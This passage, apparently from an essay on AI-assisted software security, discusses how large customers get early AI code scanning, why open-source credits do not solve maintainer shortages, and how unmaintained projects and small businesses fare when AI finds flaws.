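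Large customers also get the best tools early. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered enterprise customers code scans by Claude Mythos 5 in August. The company also committed $35 million in credits to open-source security work. Credits pay for more AI use, but a small project may not have enough people to check reports or to test and release patches.

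Unmaintained projects are in the worst position. AI can find a flaw in an abandoned package and write a fix, but nobody is there to release it, and other programs may go on using the vulnerable version for years. A small business with its own software, such as the shop, is somewhat better off because it controls the code. It could pay for an AI review of every change, but someone would still have to tell the reviewer which customers are allowed to see which invoices.
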